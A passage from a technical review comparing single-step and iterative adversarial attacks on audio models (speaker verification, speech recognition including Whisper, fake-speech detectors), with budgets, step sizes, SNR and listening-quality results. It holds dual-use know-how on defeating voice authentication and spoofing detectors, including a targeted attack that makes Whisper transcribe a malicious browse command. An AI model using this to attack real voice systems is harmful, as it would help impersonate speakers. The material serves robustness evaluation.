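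Audio studies tend to use higher ratios. In a comparison of defences for speaker-recognition systems, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) set α = ε/5 and ran 7, 50 or 100 steps. *aaeCAPTCHA* used ε = 350, α = 40 and 50 steps in one setting against a speech recogniser. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 steps of ε/25 against Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept ε at 30 and α at 1 and varied the number of steps from 5 to 200. The last column of the table gives the largest number of early steps a value can take in the wrong direction and still reach the edge.

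| Study | Task | ε | α | Steps | Nα/ε | Wrong steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Speaker verification | 30 | 1 | 10 | 0.33 | cannot reach the edge |
| Ma | Price charts | up to 2/255 | ε/10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Photographs | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Speaker identification | 0.0001 to 0.2 | ε/5 | 7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Bai and colleagues | Speaker verification | 30 | 1 | 50 | 1.7 | 10 |
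| Liao and colleagues | Speech recognition | 0.02 | ε/25 | 50 | 2 | 12 |
| *aaeCAPTCHA* | Speech recognition | 350 | 40 | 50 | 5.7 | 32 |
| Bai and colleagues | Speaker verification | 30 | 1 | 200 | 6.7 | 140 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Speaker identification | 0.0001 to 0.2 | ε/5 | 100 | 20 | 90 |

In tests by Bai and colleagues, taking more steps made the attack much more effective. They measured the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts strangers as often as it rejects genuine speakers. For ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used model, the EER rose from 1.25% without an attack to 27.9% after ten steps, 70.6% after 50 and 80.6% after 200.

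The first of these increases came from both more steps and three times the usable budget, because ten steps can change a sample by at most 10, while 50 steps can reach the full 30. Both longer attacks could reach the full budget, so the further rise of ten points comes from better searching alone. Bai and colleagues varied the step count deliberately to get attacks of different strength, but a reader who sees only "ε = 30, ten steps" would overestimate how strong an attack the model had withstood.

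The same condition applies to L2 attacks whose steps have a fixed L2 length. Bai and colleagues ran one with α = 500 and ε = 6,400, which needs 13 steps to reach the edge of the budget. Their ten-step version therefore also stopped before the edge, but it got much closer than the max-norm version, and its EER was correspondingly higher, at 33.8%.

### Steps that are too large

A high ratio Nα/ε makes the attack less precise when the number of steps is limited. If the best value for a sample lies inside the allowed range, the sample usually can't settle on it with fixed-size steps and instead alternates between two values α apart. In a 50-step attack, each step is 4% of the budget at a ratio of 2 and 40% at a ratio of 20. Only more steps can improve both reach and precision, and each step requires computing another gradient.

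Liao and colleagues tested this trade-off on a validation set. They kept 50 steps and tried step sizes of ε/50, ε/25 and ε/10, which give ratios of 1, 2 and 5, with five budgets from 0.001 to 0.02. They rejected any combination that scored below 2.5 on one of three automatic measures of speech quality, then chose the one with the highest error rate. The chosen combination had a ratio of 2. This doesn't prove that 2 is best for fooling the model, because larger steps may push more samples to the limit of the budget and so fail the quality test. The chosen budget was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have passed.

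Small steps may help when the gradient is noisy. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) tests a speaker-recognition model whose defence transforms the input at random, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Averaging the gradient over many random transformations makes it more reliable but takes a lot of computation. The paper conjectures that small steps also help, because the attack then oscillates less, but in its experiments reducing α below about ε/40 made the attack weaker.

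The coverage condition suggests why. Suppose that noise gives a sample the right sign only 60% of the time. In 100 steps, the sample moves forward about 60 times and back about 40, a net movement of about 20α. To reach the edge, α must be about ε/20, five times as large as with perfect signs. More generally, if a share p of the signs is right, the condition becomes roughly (2p − 1)Nα ≥ ε. With p = 0.6, a step size of ε/40 would need about 200 steps.

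### Shrinking steps and momentum

An attack can start with large steps and shrink them, so that samples can still reach the edge of the allowed range but the final adjustments are fine. The coverage condition then applies to the sum of all the step sizes. For example, if a 50-step attack starts with α = ε/4 and halves it after every ten steps, the steps add up to about 4.8ε and the last ones are only ε/64. A fixed step with the same total would be about ε/10, six times as large as those last steps. But if the attack halved α after *every* step, the total would stay below ε/2 and no sample could reach the edge.

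A fixed schedule may shrink the steps too early or too late. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced Auto-PGD for image classifiers, which adjusts the step size α during the attack. It starts with α = 2ε. Under the max norm, a first step this large takes every value with a non-zero gradient to an edge of its range. At checkpoints fixed in advance, the algorithm tests whether the loss has grown fast enough. If not, it halves α and restarts from the best point found so far. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the result as an exploration phase followed by an exploitation phase. The user only has to choose the budget and the number of iterations.

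In the two-variable example from earlier, the attack from (0, 0) with α = 0.25 alternated between losses of 0.31 and 0.25. If it halves α and restarts from its best point, (0.25, 0.25), it reaches (0.375, 0.375), where the loss is 0.328. Halving α again takes it to (0.3125, 0.3125) and a loss of 0.332, almost the highest value on the line where x₁ = x₂. But the two inputs still move together, so halving the step can't take the attack to the corners where the loss is 3.

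All the audio attacks in the table above use a fixed step size. Auto-PGD's step-size rule could replace it without changing the front end or the loss, since Auto-PGD needs only the loss and its gradient at each step.

Momentum reduces oscillation in a different way. Suppose the normalised gradients for one sample, in arbitrary units, are 5, −4, 5 and −4. I-FGSM moves the sample up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 adds up the gradients, giving totals of 5, 1, 6 and 2. These are all positive, so the sample moves up four times. However, a large total takes longer to reverse when the sample really has gone too far.

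Momentum has had mixed results against the model under attack. Bai and colleagues found that it made almost no difference. The EER was 69.4% with momentum and 70.6% without it after 50 steps, and 81.2% and 80.6% after 200. Liao and colleagues found a large gain with the same ε, α and number of steps. Momentum raised Whisper's word error rate on English audiobooks from 61.1% to 77.7%, but the attacked speech also scored worse for quality on two of the three measures. Momentum makes the updates to each sample reverse direction less often, so more samples probably end at the edge of the budget, and some of the gain may come from a louder perturbation.

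### Checking that the attack has converged

An attack can stop too early or get stuck, and either makes the model look more robust than it is. Random restarts help when the attack gets stuck. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019), which attacks detectors of fake speech, keeps the run with the highest loss. For transcripts, it may be better to keep the result with the highest word error rate after decoding, because a higher loss doesn't always mean more wrong words.

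Restarts require a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues used ten restarts of up to 100 steps, or up to 1,000 gradients for each recording. Attacking all 1,283 recordings in their test set at one budget therefore takes up to almost 1.3 million gradients, compared with 1,283 for FGSM.

An evaluator can check whether an attack has stopped too early by doubling the number of steps while keeping α and ε the same. If the error rate barely changes, the original number was probably enough. By this test, 50 steps were too few for Bai and colleagues' attack, since the error rate was still rising between 50 and 200. It also helps to try a smaller and a larger α, because an attack that jumps between two points can run for thousands of steps without improving, and its flat loss curve looks the same as convergence.

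Another check is to set the budget ε to the amplitude of the loudest sample in the recording. The attack can then erase the recording, and no model can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays high, the attack has failed to find perturbations that certainly exist. The cause might be a vanishing gradient, a step that is too small or a mistake in the code.

### Converting the budget into decibels

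On the scale of −1 to 1, a budget of 0.002 is about 66 integer steps in 16-bit audio, where 32,768 steps equal 1, and a budget of 350 steps is about 0.011. Sometimes the reader has to work out the scale. Bai and colleagues give a value of 30, which makes sense only for 16-bit integers because samples on the other scale never exceed 1, and which corresponds to about 0.0009. Their α of 1 is then the smallest change a 16-bit file can store, so the attack avoids the rounding problem described earlier.

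The budget also sets a limit on how loud the perturbation can be compared with the speech. When all n samples change by the full ε, the L2 norm of δ is ε√n, as before. The L2 norm of the speech is s√n, where s is its root-mean-square (RMS) level, the square root of the average squared sample. The length cancels, which leaves

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(s/ε).

For speech with an RMS level s of 0.05 and ε = 0.002, s/ε is 25. Changing every sample by ±ε gives an SNR of 28 dB, the lowest possible within the budget. FGSM comes very close to this, while I-FGSM often changes some samples by less than ε. If half of the samples change by ±ε and the other half by ±ε/2, the SNR is 2 dB higher.

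The table applies the formula to budgets from several studies. The SNR column assumes speech with an RMS level of 0.05 in every case, so it compares the budgets rather than the studies' actual recordings.

| Study | ε on the scale of −1 to 1 | 16-bit integer steps | Lowest possible SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 0.0009 | 30 | 34.7 dB |
| *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* | 0.002 | 66 | 28.0 dB |
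| *FoolHD* | 0.004 | 131 | 21.9 dB |
| *aaeCAPTCHA* | 0.011 | 350 | 13.4 dB |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.02 | 655 | 8.0 dB |
| Joshi and colleagues, second-largest budget | 0.1 | 3,277 | −6.0 dB |

Bai and colleagues report an average SNR of 34.7 dB for a 50-step attack with momentum, which fits the formula well. Their version of the SNR ignores differences in overall volume. The exact match is partly luck, since the RMS level of their recordings may not be 0.05, but it confirms that their budget is expressed on the 16-bit integer scale.

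The budgets in the table differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because the studies have different aims. An audio CAPTCHA should be easy for people to pass and hard for machines, so its noise can be audible as long as people still understand the words. An attack meant to go unnoticed needs a much smaller budget. At ε = 0.1 the perturbation can be twice as large as the speech, and Joshi and colleagues call such noise very perceptible. They point out that most speech samples lie close to zero, so even a budget that is small next to the maximum of 1 is large compared with a typical sample.

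Testing at a single budget can also miss differences between models. Joshi and colleagues used BIM to attack five speaker-identification networks and a combination of three of them. At ε = 0.01, the accuracy of all five networks was between 0% and 0.2%, so they looked equally weak. At ε = 0.001, their accuracy ranged from 2.2% to 30.5%, and the combination reached 66.4%. At ε = 0.0001, every network's accuracy was above 80%. Plotting accuracy against several budgets shows where each model begins to fail.

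### Loud and quiet recordings

With a fixed ε of 0.002, the lowest possible SNR is 34 dB for a loud recording with an RMS level of 0.1, but only 8 dB for a quiet one with a level of 0.005. The attack is therefore much easier on the quiet recording, and an average over both partly reflects how close the speakers were to their microphones.

Some models show this effect even though they process quiet and loud speech almost identically. The networks of Joshi and colleagues use log-mel features and subtract each band's average over a short period. Halving a recording's amplitude reduces the energy in every band to a quarter, which lowers every log-mel value by the same constant. Subtracting the average cancels that constant, so the network receives practically the same features. But halving the amplitude while keeping ε fixed is equivalent to doubling ε for the original recording.

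Setting the budget by SNR avoids this. To guarantee an SNR of at least R decibels, the evaluator measures each recording's RMS level s and sets

ε = s · 10^(−R/20).

For R = 28, the loud recording gets a budget of 0.004 and the quiet one a budget of 0.0002. The rest of I-FGSM doesn't change.

*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) mentions a version of PGD that limits the perturbation directly by a minimum SNR, which amounts to an L2 budget that grows with the energy of the recording. Unlike a max-norm limit, this allows the attack to concentrate its changes in a few samples. In one second of speech with an RMS level of 0.05, a limit of 28 dB allows an L2 norm of about 0.25. The attack could change all 16,000 samples by 0.002 each, or change a single sample by 0.25, which would probably sound like a click.

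A different drawback of a plain L2 budget is that it doesn't grow with the length of the recording. Bai and colleagues used an L2 budget of 6,400, which allows an average change of 30 integer steps per sample in a 2.8-second recording, but only 15 in a recording four times as long.

Silence can lower a budget based on SNR. If five seconds of speech are followed by five seconds of silence, the RMS level of the whole file drops from 0.05 to about 0.035. The budget for 28 dB then falls from 0.002 to 0.0014, even though the speech is the same. Measuring s only during speech prevents this, but it doesn't make the perturbation less noticeable in the pauses.

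### Can people hear the perturbation?

A budget in decibels still doesn't measure what a listener would notice. *FoolHD* compares FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.004 using automatic scores meant to predict this. The model under attack identified 250 speakers from four-second clips with 98.3% accuracy. FGSM succeeded on 63.6% of the test clips and BIM with ten steps on 100%. The paper doesn't give BIM's step size, so we can't calculate the ratio Nα/ε.

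The researchers used two scores. PESQ predicts how people would rate speech quality, from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent. The other, based on just noticeable differences (JND), comes from a neural network trained on people's judgements of whether two recordings sound the same. In the researchers' preliminary tests, the JND score ranged from 0 for identical files to about 5 for a signal compared with random noise.

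| Attack | Success | PESQ (higher is better) | JND (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.6% | 3.21 | 1.29 |
| BIM, ten steps | 100% | 3.36 | 1.05 |
| FoolHD | 99.6% | 4.37 | 0.97 |

BIM had a higher success rate than FGSM and scored better on both quality measures. This fits the observation that iterative attacks often change samples by less than the full ε, which makes their perturbations quieter at the same ε. The researchers' own attack, FoolHD, trains a network to produce perturbations that keep each frame's MFCCs close to those of the original. They conclude from the comparison that limiting the max norm is not enough to make the attacked recording sound like the original.

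PESQ supports that conclusion more strongly than the JND score does. FoolHD leads BIM by a point on PESQ but by only 0.08 on JND, where scores for individual clips vary by about 0.8. If the JND score is right, BIM's perturbations are hardly more noticeable than FoolHD's. A smaller budget doesn't remove the doubt either. Bai and colleagues report a PESQ of 3.78 for their attack at about 35 dB. They used a different version of PESQ and different recordings, so the value isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

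Listening tests could show which budgets keep the perturbation inaudible, but the existing tests don't establish this for I-FGSM. Gong and Poellabauer asked ten listeners whether attacked recordings sounded like natural speech, and speech with audible hiss can still sound natural. Liao and colleagues did ask ten volunteers whether they could hear a difference between clean and attacked clips, but tested only their own attack on speech features. For I-FGSM, researchers could play listeners a clean clip, an attacked clip and then one of the two again, and ask which one was repeated. People who can't hear the perturbation will be right about half the time. Repeating the test at several values of ε would show the budget at which listeners begin to do better.

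### Limits based on masking

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in time and frequency. This effect is called masking, and audio compression formats such as MP3 rely on it. An attack can also use masking, by putting most of the perturbation where the recording makes it hardest to hear.

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* does this for systems that remove noise from speech. The attack tries to make such a system output a completely different sentence. It perturbs a spectrogram that includes phase and has one value for each combination of time and frequency. Before the attack starts, a model of human hearing from the MPEG-1 standard estimates a threshold H, in decibels, for each value. A perturbation below H should be inaudible.

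At every iteration, the attack measures the current level D of the perturbation at each time and frequency and calculates the headroom, H − D. It then adds a tolerance λ, replaces negative results with zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. The attack multiplies the gradient by the resulting mask. Suppose the headroom at three frequencies is 15, −5 and −30 dB, and λ is 20. Adding λ gives 35, 15 and −10, and the last becomes 0. After rescaling, the mask is 1, 0.43 and 0, so the first frequency gets the full update, the second gets less than half of it and the third gets none.

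With the tolerance λ set to 20, the attack can keep strengthening the perturbation until it is 20 dB above the estimated threshold, so it is likely to be audible. Where the perturbation is already too loud, the mask stops the attack from adding more but doesn't remove the excess.

A second limit controls the perturbation's total energy by shrinking the whole perturbation after any step that leaves its L2 norm greater than ε. This ε applies to the spectrogram, so its values can't be compared with the waveform budgets above. The attack ran for 150 iterations on each of 100 pairs of recordings. The table gives the results for a network that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech. WER is again measured against the attacker's sentence, so a low value means a successful attack. POLQA, a successor to PESQ, compares the input before and after the attack, and higher values mean a smaller audible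 change.

| λ | ε | WER | POLQA | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mask | no limit | 2% | 1.34 | −2.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 15 | 17% | 2.26 | 5.6 dB |
| 20 dB | 10 | 20% | 3.19 | 12.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 3 | 117% | 4.59 | 32.5 dB |

Reducing ε makes the perturbation quieter and eventually makes the attack fail. With ε fixed at 10, tightening the mask by lowering λ from 40 to 0 raised the WER from 20% to 137%, but the SNR stayed between about 8 and 13 dB and POLQA between 2.55 and 3.19. By these measures, the stricter mask made the attack fail without making the perturbation less audible. Listeners might notice an improvement that the scores miss, but the study includes no listening test. The original recordings also contained background noise, which hides more of the perturbation than clean speech would.

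In I-FGSM, only the zeros in this mask would have any effect. The attack in the study takes steps proportional to the gradient, so multiplying the gradient by 0.43 makes the step smaller. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which multiplying by 0.43 doesn't change. An I-FGSM attack would have to apply the mask after taking the sign, or give each time and frequency its own budget, as Schwarzer and colleagues did in their attack on speech denoisers.

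## How much more does iteration achieve than a single step?

*aaeCAPTCHA* provides the closest comparison on speech recognition. It tests the single-step and iterative attacks on the recogniser DeepSpeech, using the same 500 clips, CTC loss and budgets for both. The clips are about nine words long and come from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. The budgets are in 16-bit integer steps.

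| ε | WER, FGSM | WER, iterative | Clips with an error, FGSM | Clips with an error, iterative | SNR, FGSM | SNR, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 55.7% | 111.8% | 94.8% | 100% | 17.0 dB | 17.5 dB |
| 300 | 59.8% | 112.3% | 96.0% | 100% | 15.4 dB | 16.2 dB |
| 350 | 63.5% | 112.5% | 97.2% | 100% | 14.0 dB | 15.0 dB |
| 400 | 67.6% | 112.2% | 98.4% | 100% | 12.9 dB | 14.1 dB |

In a nine-word clip, FGSM at ε = 250 caused about five word errors and the iterative attack caused about ten, including some inserted words. Without an attack, the model's word error rate was 6.6%.

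A single step does almost as well as iteration when measured by the share of clips with an error. But a clip counts if even one word is wrong, and DeepSpeech made at least one error in 34% of the clips before any attack. Iteration therefore helps an attacker little if the goal is any mistake in the transcript, but a lot if the goal is to make the transcript useless.

The researchers call their iterative attack PGD, but it is I-FGSM because it starts from δ = 0, takes sign steps and clips the result. The reported figures are averages over 81 combinations of step count (20 to 100) and step size (20 to 100). Even the smallest combination, 20 steps of size 20, can move a sample by 400, so every run could use its full budget. The standard deviation of the WER across combinations was below three points, so the advantage over FGSM doesn't depend on a particular choice of settings.

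I-FGSM at ε = 250 also did far more damage than FGSM at ε = 400, with a perturbation 4.7 dB quieter. For their CAPTCHA, the researchers chose ε = 350 with 50 steps of size 40. This moved the average sample by about 257, or 73% of ε, whereas FGSM moves practically every sample by the full ε.

Between ε = 250 and ε = 400 the iterative attack's WER hardly changed. Once nearly every word is wrong, raising the loss further does little more damage to the transcript, so these budgets are too large to show how the attack's strength grows. The researchers mention that at ε = 200 the WER usually stayed at or below about 80%. That would mean a jump of about 30 points between 200 and 250, then no rise up to 400. They don't say how many steps the runs at ε = 200 used, so it may have been fewer.

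They then tested the finished recordings on recognisers that had not been used to compute the perturbations. The WER on these had been between 2.5% and 8.3%. It rose to 56% on Jasper and to between 75% and 80% on DeepSpeech 2, Wave2Letter+, Lingvo and Kaldi. On three commercial services, it was 35% for Google, 37% for Wit.ai and 59% for IBM Watson. The researchers ran only the iterative attack on these systems, so the figures don't show whether iteration helped. On images, the single-step perturbations transferred to a second model better than the iterative ones did.

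### Making the model write a chosen sentence

For targeted attacks on transcripts, the evidence against a single step is stronger. Carlini and Wagner plotted DeepSpeech's CTC loss for a target phrase along two straight lines from the same recording, one towards an adversarial example they had already found and the other in the FGSM direction. Near the recording, the loss fell faster in the FGSM direction, as expected from the method's derivation. But it soon levelled off far above 10, the value below which DeepSpeech transcribed the audio as the target phrase. Along the other line, the loss kept falling until the attack worked.

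A loss of 10 is low enough for an attack to succeed on a 30-letter phrase. It gives the whole phrase a probability of only about 0.00005, but if the loss is spread evenly, each letter has a loss of about a third. That corresponds to a probability of about 72%, which makes each letter more likely than any alternative.

Carlini and Wagner argued that computing the MFCCs and passing through many recurrent steps makes the output too nonlinear for a single attack step to work. Both probably contribute, but they can't be the whole cause, because a single step almost never reached a randomly chosen class in their earlier tests on Inception v3, which has neither. Target length could also matter, because a sentence needs dozens of letters to be right at once and the best direction for one letter may be wrong for another. The plot can't separate these causes. Attacking the MFCCs directly would remove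 their computation from the comparison, and repeating the test on a purely convolutional recogniser would remove the recurrence.

The successful attack in this study used the Adam optimiser for up to 5,000 iterations. The study therefore shows that one step is too few to produce a chosen sentence, but not that many *sign* steps are enough. The weighted-sampling attack by Liu, Wan and colleagues did reach exact target sentences with repeated sign steps. However, it didn't clip the perturbation to a fixed budget, so we can't infer from its success how often I-FGSM would succeed within a given ε.

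Plain I-FGSM seems to be enough when the attack has to change only one label per clip. Srivastava (2024), in *Vulnerability of Neural Network based Speaker Recognition systems*, used it against convolutional networks that identify speakers from mel spectrograms, and could make the network mistake any speaker in LibriSpeech for any other. Srivastava also tried versions that changed only a limited number of spectrogram values, certain frequency bands or certain stretches of time. The attack perturbs the spectrogram, so it has the drawbacks described earlier for that approach.

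### Comparisons on whole clips

Four studies ran both methods on models that give each clip one label. The table shows some of their results. The ε values are on different scales, so they can't be compared between tasks.

| Task | ε | Measure | No attack | FGSM | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake speech | 1 | EER | 3.9% | 36.5% | 54.4% |
| Detecting fake speech | 5 | EER | 3.9% | 48.5% | 93.1% |
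| Identifying 40 speakers | 0.001 | Accuracy | 100% | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Identifying 40 speakers | 0.1 | Accuracy | 100% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Verifying a speaker | 0.0001 | EER | 2.2% | 18.7% | 48.9% |
| Recognising a word from sound and video | 256 and 4 | Accuracy | 97.2% | 38.3% | 0.07% |
| Recognising emotion in English | 0.25 | Accuracy | 91.1% | 14.6% | 5.9% |
| Recognising emotion in Italian | 0.5 for FGSM, 0.25 for iterative | Accuracy | 87.2% | 7.0% | 7.6% |

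The fake-speech results come from *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, which tests three detectors. The table shows the largest. An equal error rate of 50% means the detector can no longer tell real speech from fake, and a rate above 50% means it tends to rank fake speech as more genuine than real speech. At ε = 5, FGSM brought all three detectors to between 48% and 52%, and the iterative attack brought them to between 87% and 93%. Noise that merely hides the evidence could bring the rate to about 50%, but raising it to around 90% requires a perturbation that reliably pushes the score the wrong way.

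This iterative attack perturbs the log spectrum and keeps the best of five runs from random starting points, so it isn't pure I-FGSM. Its steps add up to exactly ε, half of what an attack with random starts needs, so a larger step size might have widened the gap. The researchers also rebuilt the sound at ε = 5 and gave five listeners 50 pairs of original and attacked clips, asking which of the two matched a third. The listeners were right 48.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. This is one of the few tests of whether people can hear the difference, though it applies to a perturbed spectrum and not to a sign step on the waveform.

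Joshi and colleagues, who attacked speaker identification networks, found the largest gap between FGSM and the iterative attack. They perturbed the waveform, and their iterative attack took seven steps of ε/5. At ε = 0.1, where the perturbation can be louder than the speech, four of the five networks still identified between 85% and 94% of the clips correctly under FGSM, and the fifth, a transformer, identified 49.5%. The iterative attack reduced the accuracy of all five to practically zero at ε = 0.01.

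FGSM's damage at large budgets in this experiment seems to come mostly from the loudness of the perturbation. When Joshi and colleagues retrained the last layers of one network on speech with added random noise, its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.2 rose from 74.5% to 91.1%, but its accuracy under the iterative attack stayed at zero. The retrained network was also more accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.1 (93.4%) than at ε = 0.001 (90.0%). The two-variable example had the same pattern, where a long step in a good starting direction overshot the peak.

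Speaker verification proved much more fragile. With a budget of ε = 0.0001, about three levels on the 16-bit scale, seven iterations made the system useless, while FGSM left it partly working. Joshi and colleagues report an EER of exactly 50.00% for the iterative attack at both ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. Their EER calculation probably can't go above 50%, since Bai and colleagues measured over 80% for a similar attack. If so, these figures understate the difference between the iterative attack and FGSM, which reached only about 38% at both budgets.

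*Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* tests attacks that perturb both the sound and the video of a short clip, in which a model must identify which of 500 words a person is saying. FGSM left accuracy between 10.4% and 38.3%, depending on the perturbation budgets, while the iterative attack left at most 0.07%. Raising the audio budget strengthened FGSM more than raising the video budget did. At the largest video budget, raising the audio budget from 256 to 1,024 lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 10.4%. At the largest audio budget, raising the video budget from 4 to 16 lowered it only from 15.2% to 10.4%.

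The iterative attack could change the audio less than its stated budgets suggest. The researchers set the number of steps from the video budget, using the rule of Kurakin and colleagues, which gives five steps for a video budget of 4. With an audio step size of 64, five steps can change a sample by at most 320, even when the stated audio budget is 1,024. The published loudness figures confirm this limit, since they are identical for audio budgets of 512 and 1,024 and both correspond to a largest change of 320. The iterative attack therefore reduced accuracy to 0.07% using less than a third of the audio budget with which FGSM reduced it to 15.2%.

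### Where one step does as well

The clearest tie between single-step and iterative attacks is in speech emotion recognition. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* tests networks that choose between five emotions, trained separately on German, Italian and English speech. The attacks perturb standardised log-mel spectrograms. For each attack, the researchers report the setting that lowered accuracy most. On the Italian recordings, accuracy fell to 7.0% under single-step FGSM and 7.6% under iterative BIM, which is practically the same. On the German recordings, it fell to 10.9% under FGSM and 6.7% under BIM.

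FGSM needed much larger changes than BIM to achieve its results. It changed spectrogram values by an average of 0.44 on the Italian recordings and 1.07 on the German ones, compared with 0.15 and 0.16 for BIM. BIM's accuracy figures were also the same at every ε the researchers chose, whereas FGSM's varied, so picking the best ε after seeing the results favours FGSM. Only the English comparison uses the same ε for both attacks, and there BIM did better with a smaller average change.

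Similarly, both methods succeeded every time in Carlini and Wagner's untargeted image tests. A single step is most likely to match iteration when any wrong label counts as success and the perturbation budget is large, but the speaker-identification results above and those in *FoolHD* are exceptions.

### Tests on Whisper

DeepSpeech is an old recogniser. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on several hundred thousand hours of speech and works well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it is also robust to adversarial perturbations. They attacked nine versions of Whisper and, for comparison, a SpeechBrain transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. The untargeted attacks used 75 LibriSpeech recordings.

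The two kinds of PGD tested need separate treatment. The first limits the L2 norm, so it isn't a sign attack with a max-norm budget. The second limits the max norm and is closer to I-FGSM. The table gives the WER for some of the models.

| Model | Clean | White noise at 0 dB | L2 PGD at 40 dB | Max-norm PGD, ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 104% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 77.4% |
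| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 38.8% |
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 81.6% |

Olivier and Raj write that the L2 attack at 40 dB raises WER by 35 to 89 points, but their table implies a slightly wider range, from about 33 points for the large model to 90 for the multilingual tiny one. For Whisper large, an L2 perturbation at 40 dB did about as much damage as white noise as strong as the speech itself, although its amplitude was 100 times smaller.

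Training on varied recordings helped Whisper small handle white noise much better than the similarly sized SpeechBrain model, but it did no better under the L2 attack. The larger versions of Whisper resisted the attack better, though a WER of 34% is still more than 20 times the rate on clean audio.

The max-norm attack produced higher error rates than the L2 attack, but its perturbations were probably louder, so the comparison doesn't show that sign steps are stronger than L2 steps. Olivier and Raj give average SNRs of 49 dB for ε = 0.0015 and 38 dB for ε = 0.005. If every sample moved by the full budget, these figures would require speech with an RMS level of about 0.4, several times that of ordinary recordings. At an RMS level of 0.05, the lowest possible SNR for ε = 0.0015 is about 30 dB. But 0.4 would be reasonable for the highest *peak* of a recording, so the reported SNRs may compare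 peaks, as Carlini and Wagner's decibel measure does.

The experiment has no single-step attack either, so it can't show how much of the damage one step would have done. It does show that a recogniser trained on a vast amount of speech remains vulnerable to 200 steps of PGD. Liao and colleagues' 2026 test of Whisper confirms the vulnerability, with a WER of 61.1% after 50 sign steps at the much larger budget of 0.02. Bai and colleagues' 2026 results show that the gains from iteration can continue well past 50 steps on current speaker-verification models.

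For targeted attacks on Whisper, Olivier and Raj switched from PGD to Adam and ran up to 2,000 steps. They found the first token of the target sentence especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. With these changes, they made Whisper transcribe between 53% and 100% of 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", depending on the version of the model. Because Adam doesn't take sign steps, this again supports iteration in general rather than sign steps in particular.

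An easier way to corrupt a transcript is to attack language detection. Multilingual versions of Whisper first predict a single language label for the whole clip. A targeted PGD attack with only 30 steps, at an SNR of 45 dB, made the medium-sized model predict the wrong language. The WER then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, and by 16 to 60 points for well-represented languages such as English and Italian. A sequence model can thus share the weakness of a clip classifier if its output depends on one early prediction.

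### The price of the extra steps

FGSM needs one gradient per recording, and an iterative attack needs one per step. The speaker-identification attack used seven gradients, the chosen CAPTCHA setting used 50, and the untargeted attack on Whisper used 200. The fake-speech attack also needs 50 if each of its five runs has ten steps, as in the one attacked recording that the researchers illustrate.

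The benefit of extra gradients depends on the task. On DeepSpeech at ε = 350, one gradient raised the WER by 57 points, and the other 49 gradients raised it by about 48 more. On speaker identification at ε = 0.001, one gradient lowered accuracy by nine points, and the other six gradients lowered it by a further 89.

Iterative attacks take a modest amount of time in most tests. In the CAPTCHA study, attacking all 500 clips took 3.67 minutes on a server with four graphics processors, or about 0.44 seconds per clip. The researchers processed 50 clips at a time, which reduces the time per clip. On Whisper's medium version, 200 steps took about two minutes for a typical recording on one A100 processor, or roughly 0.6 seconds per step. At that rate, testing 1,000 recordings would take about 33 hours, while FGSM would need around ten minutes. The difference matters most to developers who want to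 repeat the test after every change to a model.

Comparing a single step with 50 iterations also favours iteration because it uses 50 gradients instead of one. An attacker allowed 50 gradients could instead run FGSM once from the original input and take single steps from 49 random points, then keep the result that is worst for the model. None of these audio studies compares iteration with that attack. Image tests by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that iteration would still do better, since a second gradient step raised the error rate more than a random start did.

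### When the gradient misleads the attack

Both attacks depend on the gradient pointing towards a higher loss. If part of a model obscures the gradient, either attack can fail even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget.

The simplest example is a model that rounds each input value to the nearest 0.1 before using it, so that 0.37 becomes 0.4. A tiny change to 0.37 still gives 0.4, so the derivative is zero and so is its sign. Neither FGSM nor 1,000 iterations of I-FGSM would move the value, even though lowering it to 0.34 would change the rounded value to 0.3 and might change the model's answer. The attacker can avoid this problem by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

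The approximation works only if it resembles what the hidden part does. Joshi and colleagues tested a defence that converts each recording into a log-mel spectrogram and then uses a vocoder, a neural network, to generate a new waveform from it. They attacked the defended system both with approximate gradients for the vocoder and with exact ones. The table shows the speaker identification accuracy.

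| Attack | ε | Approximate gradients | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01 | 99.1% | 93.6% |
| Iterative | 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| Iterative | 0.1 | 97.2% | 0.8% |
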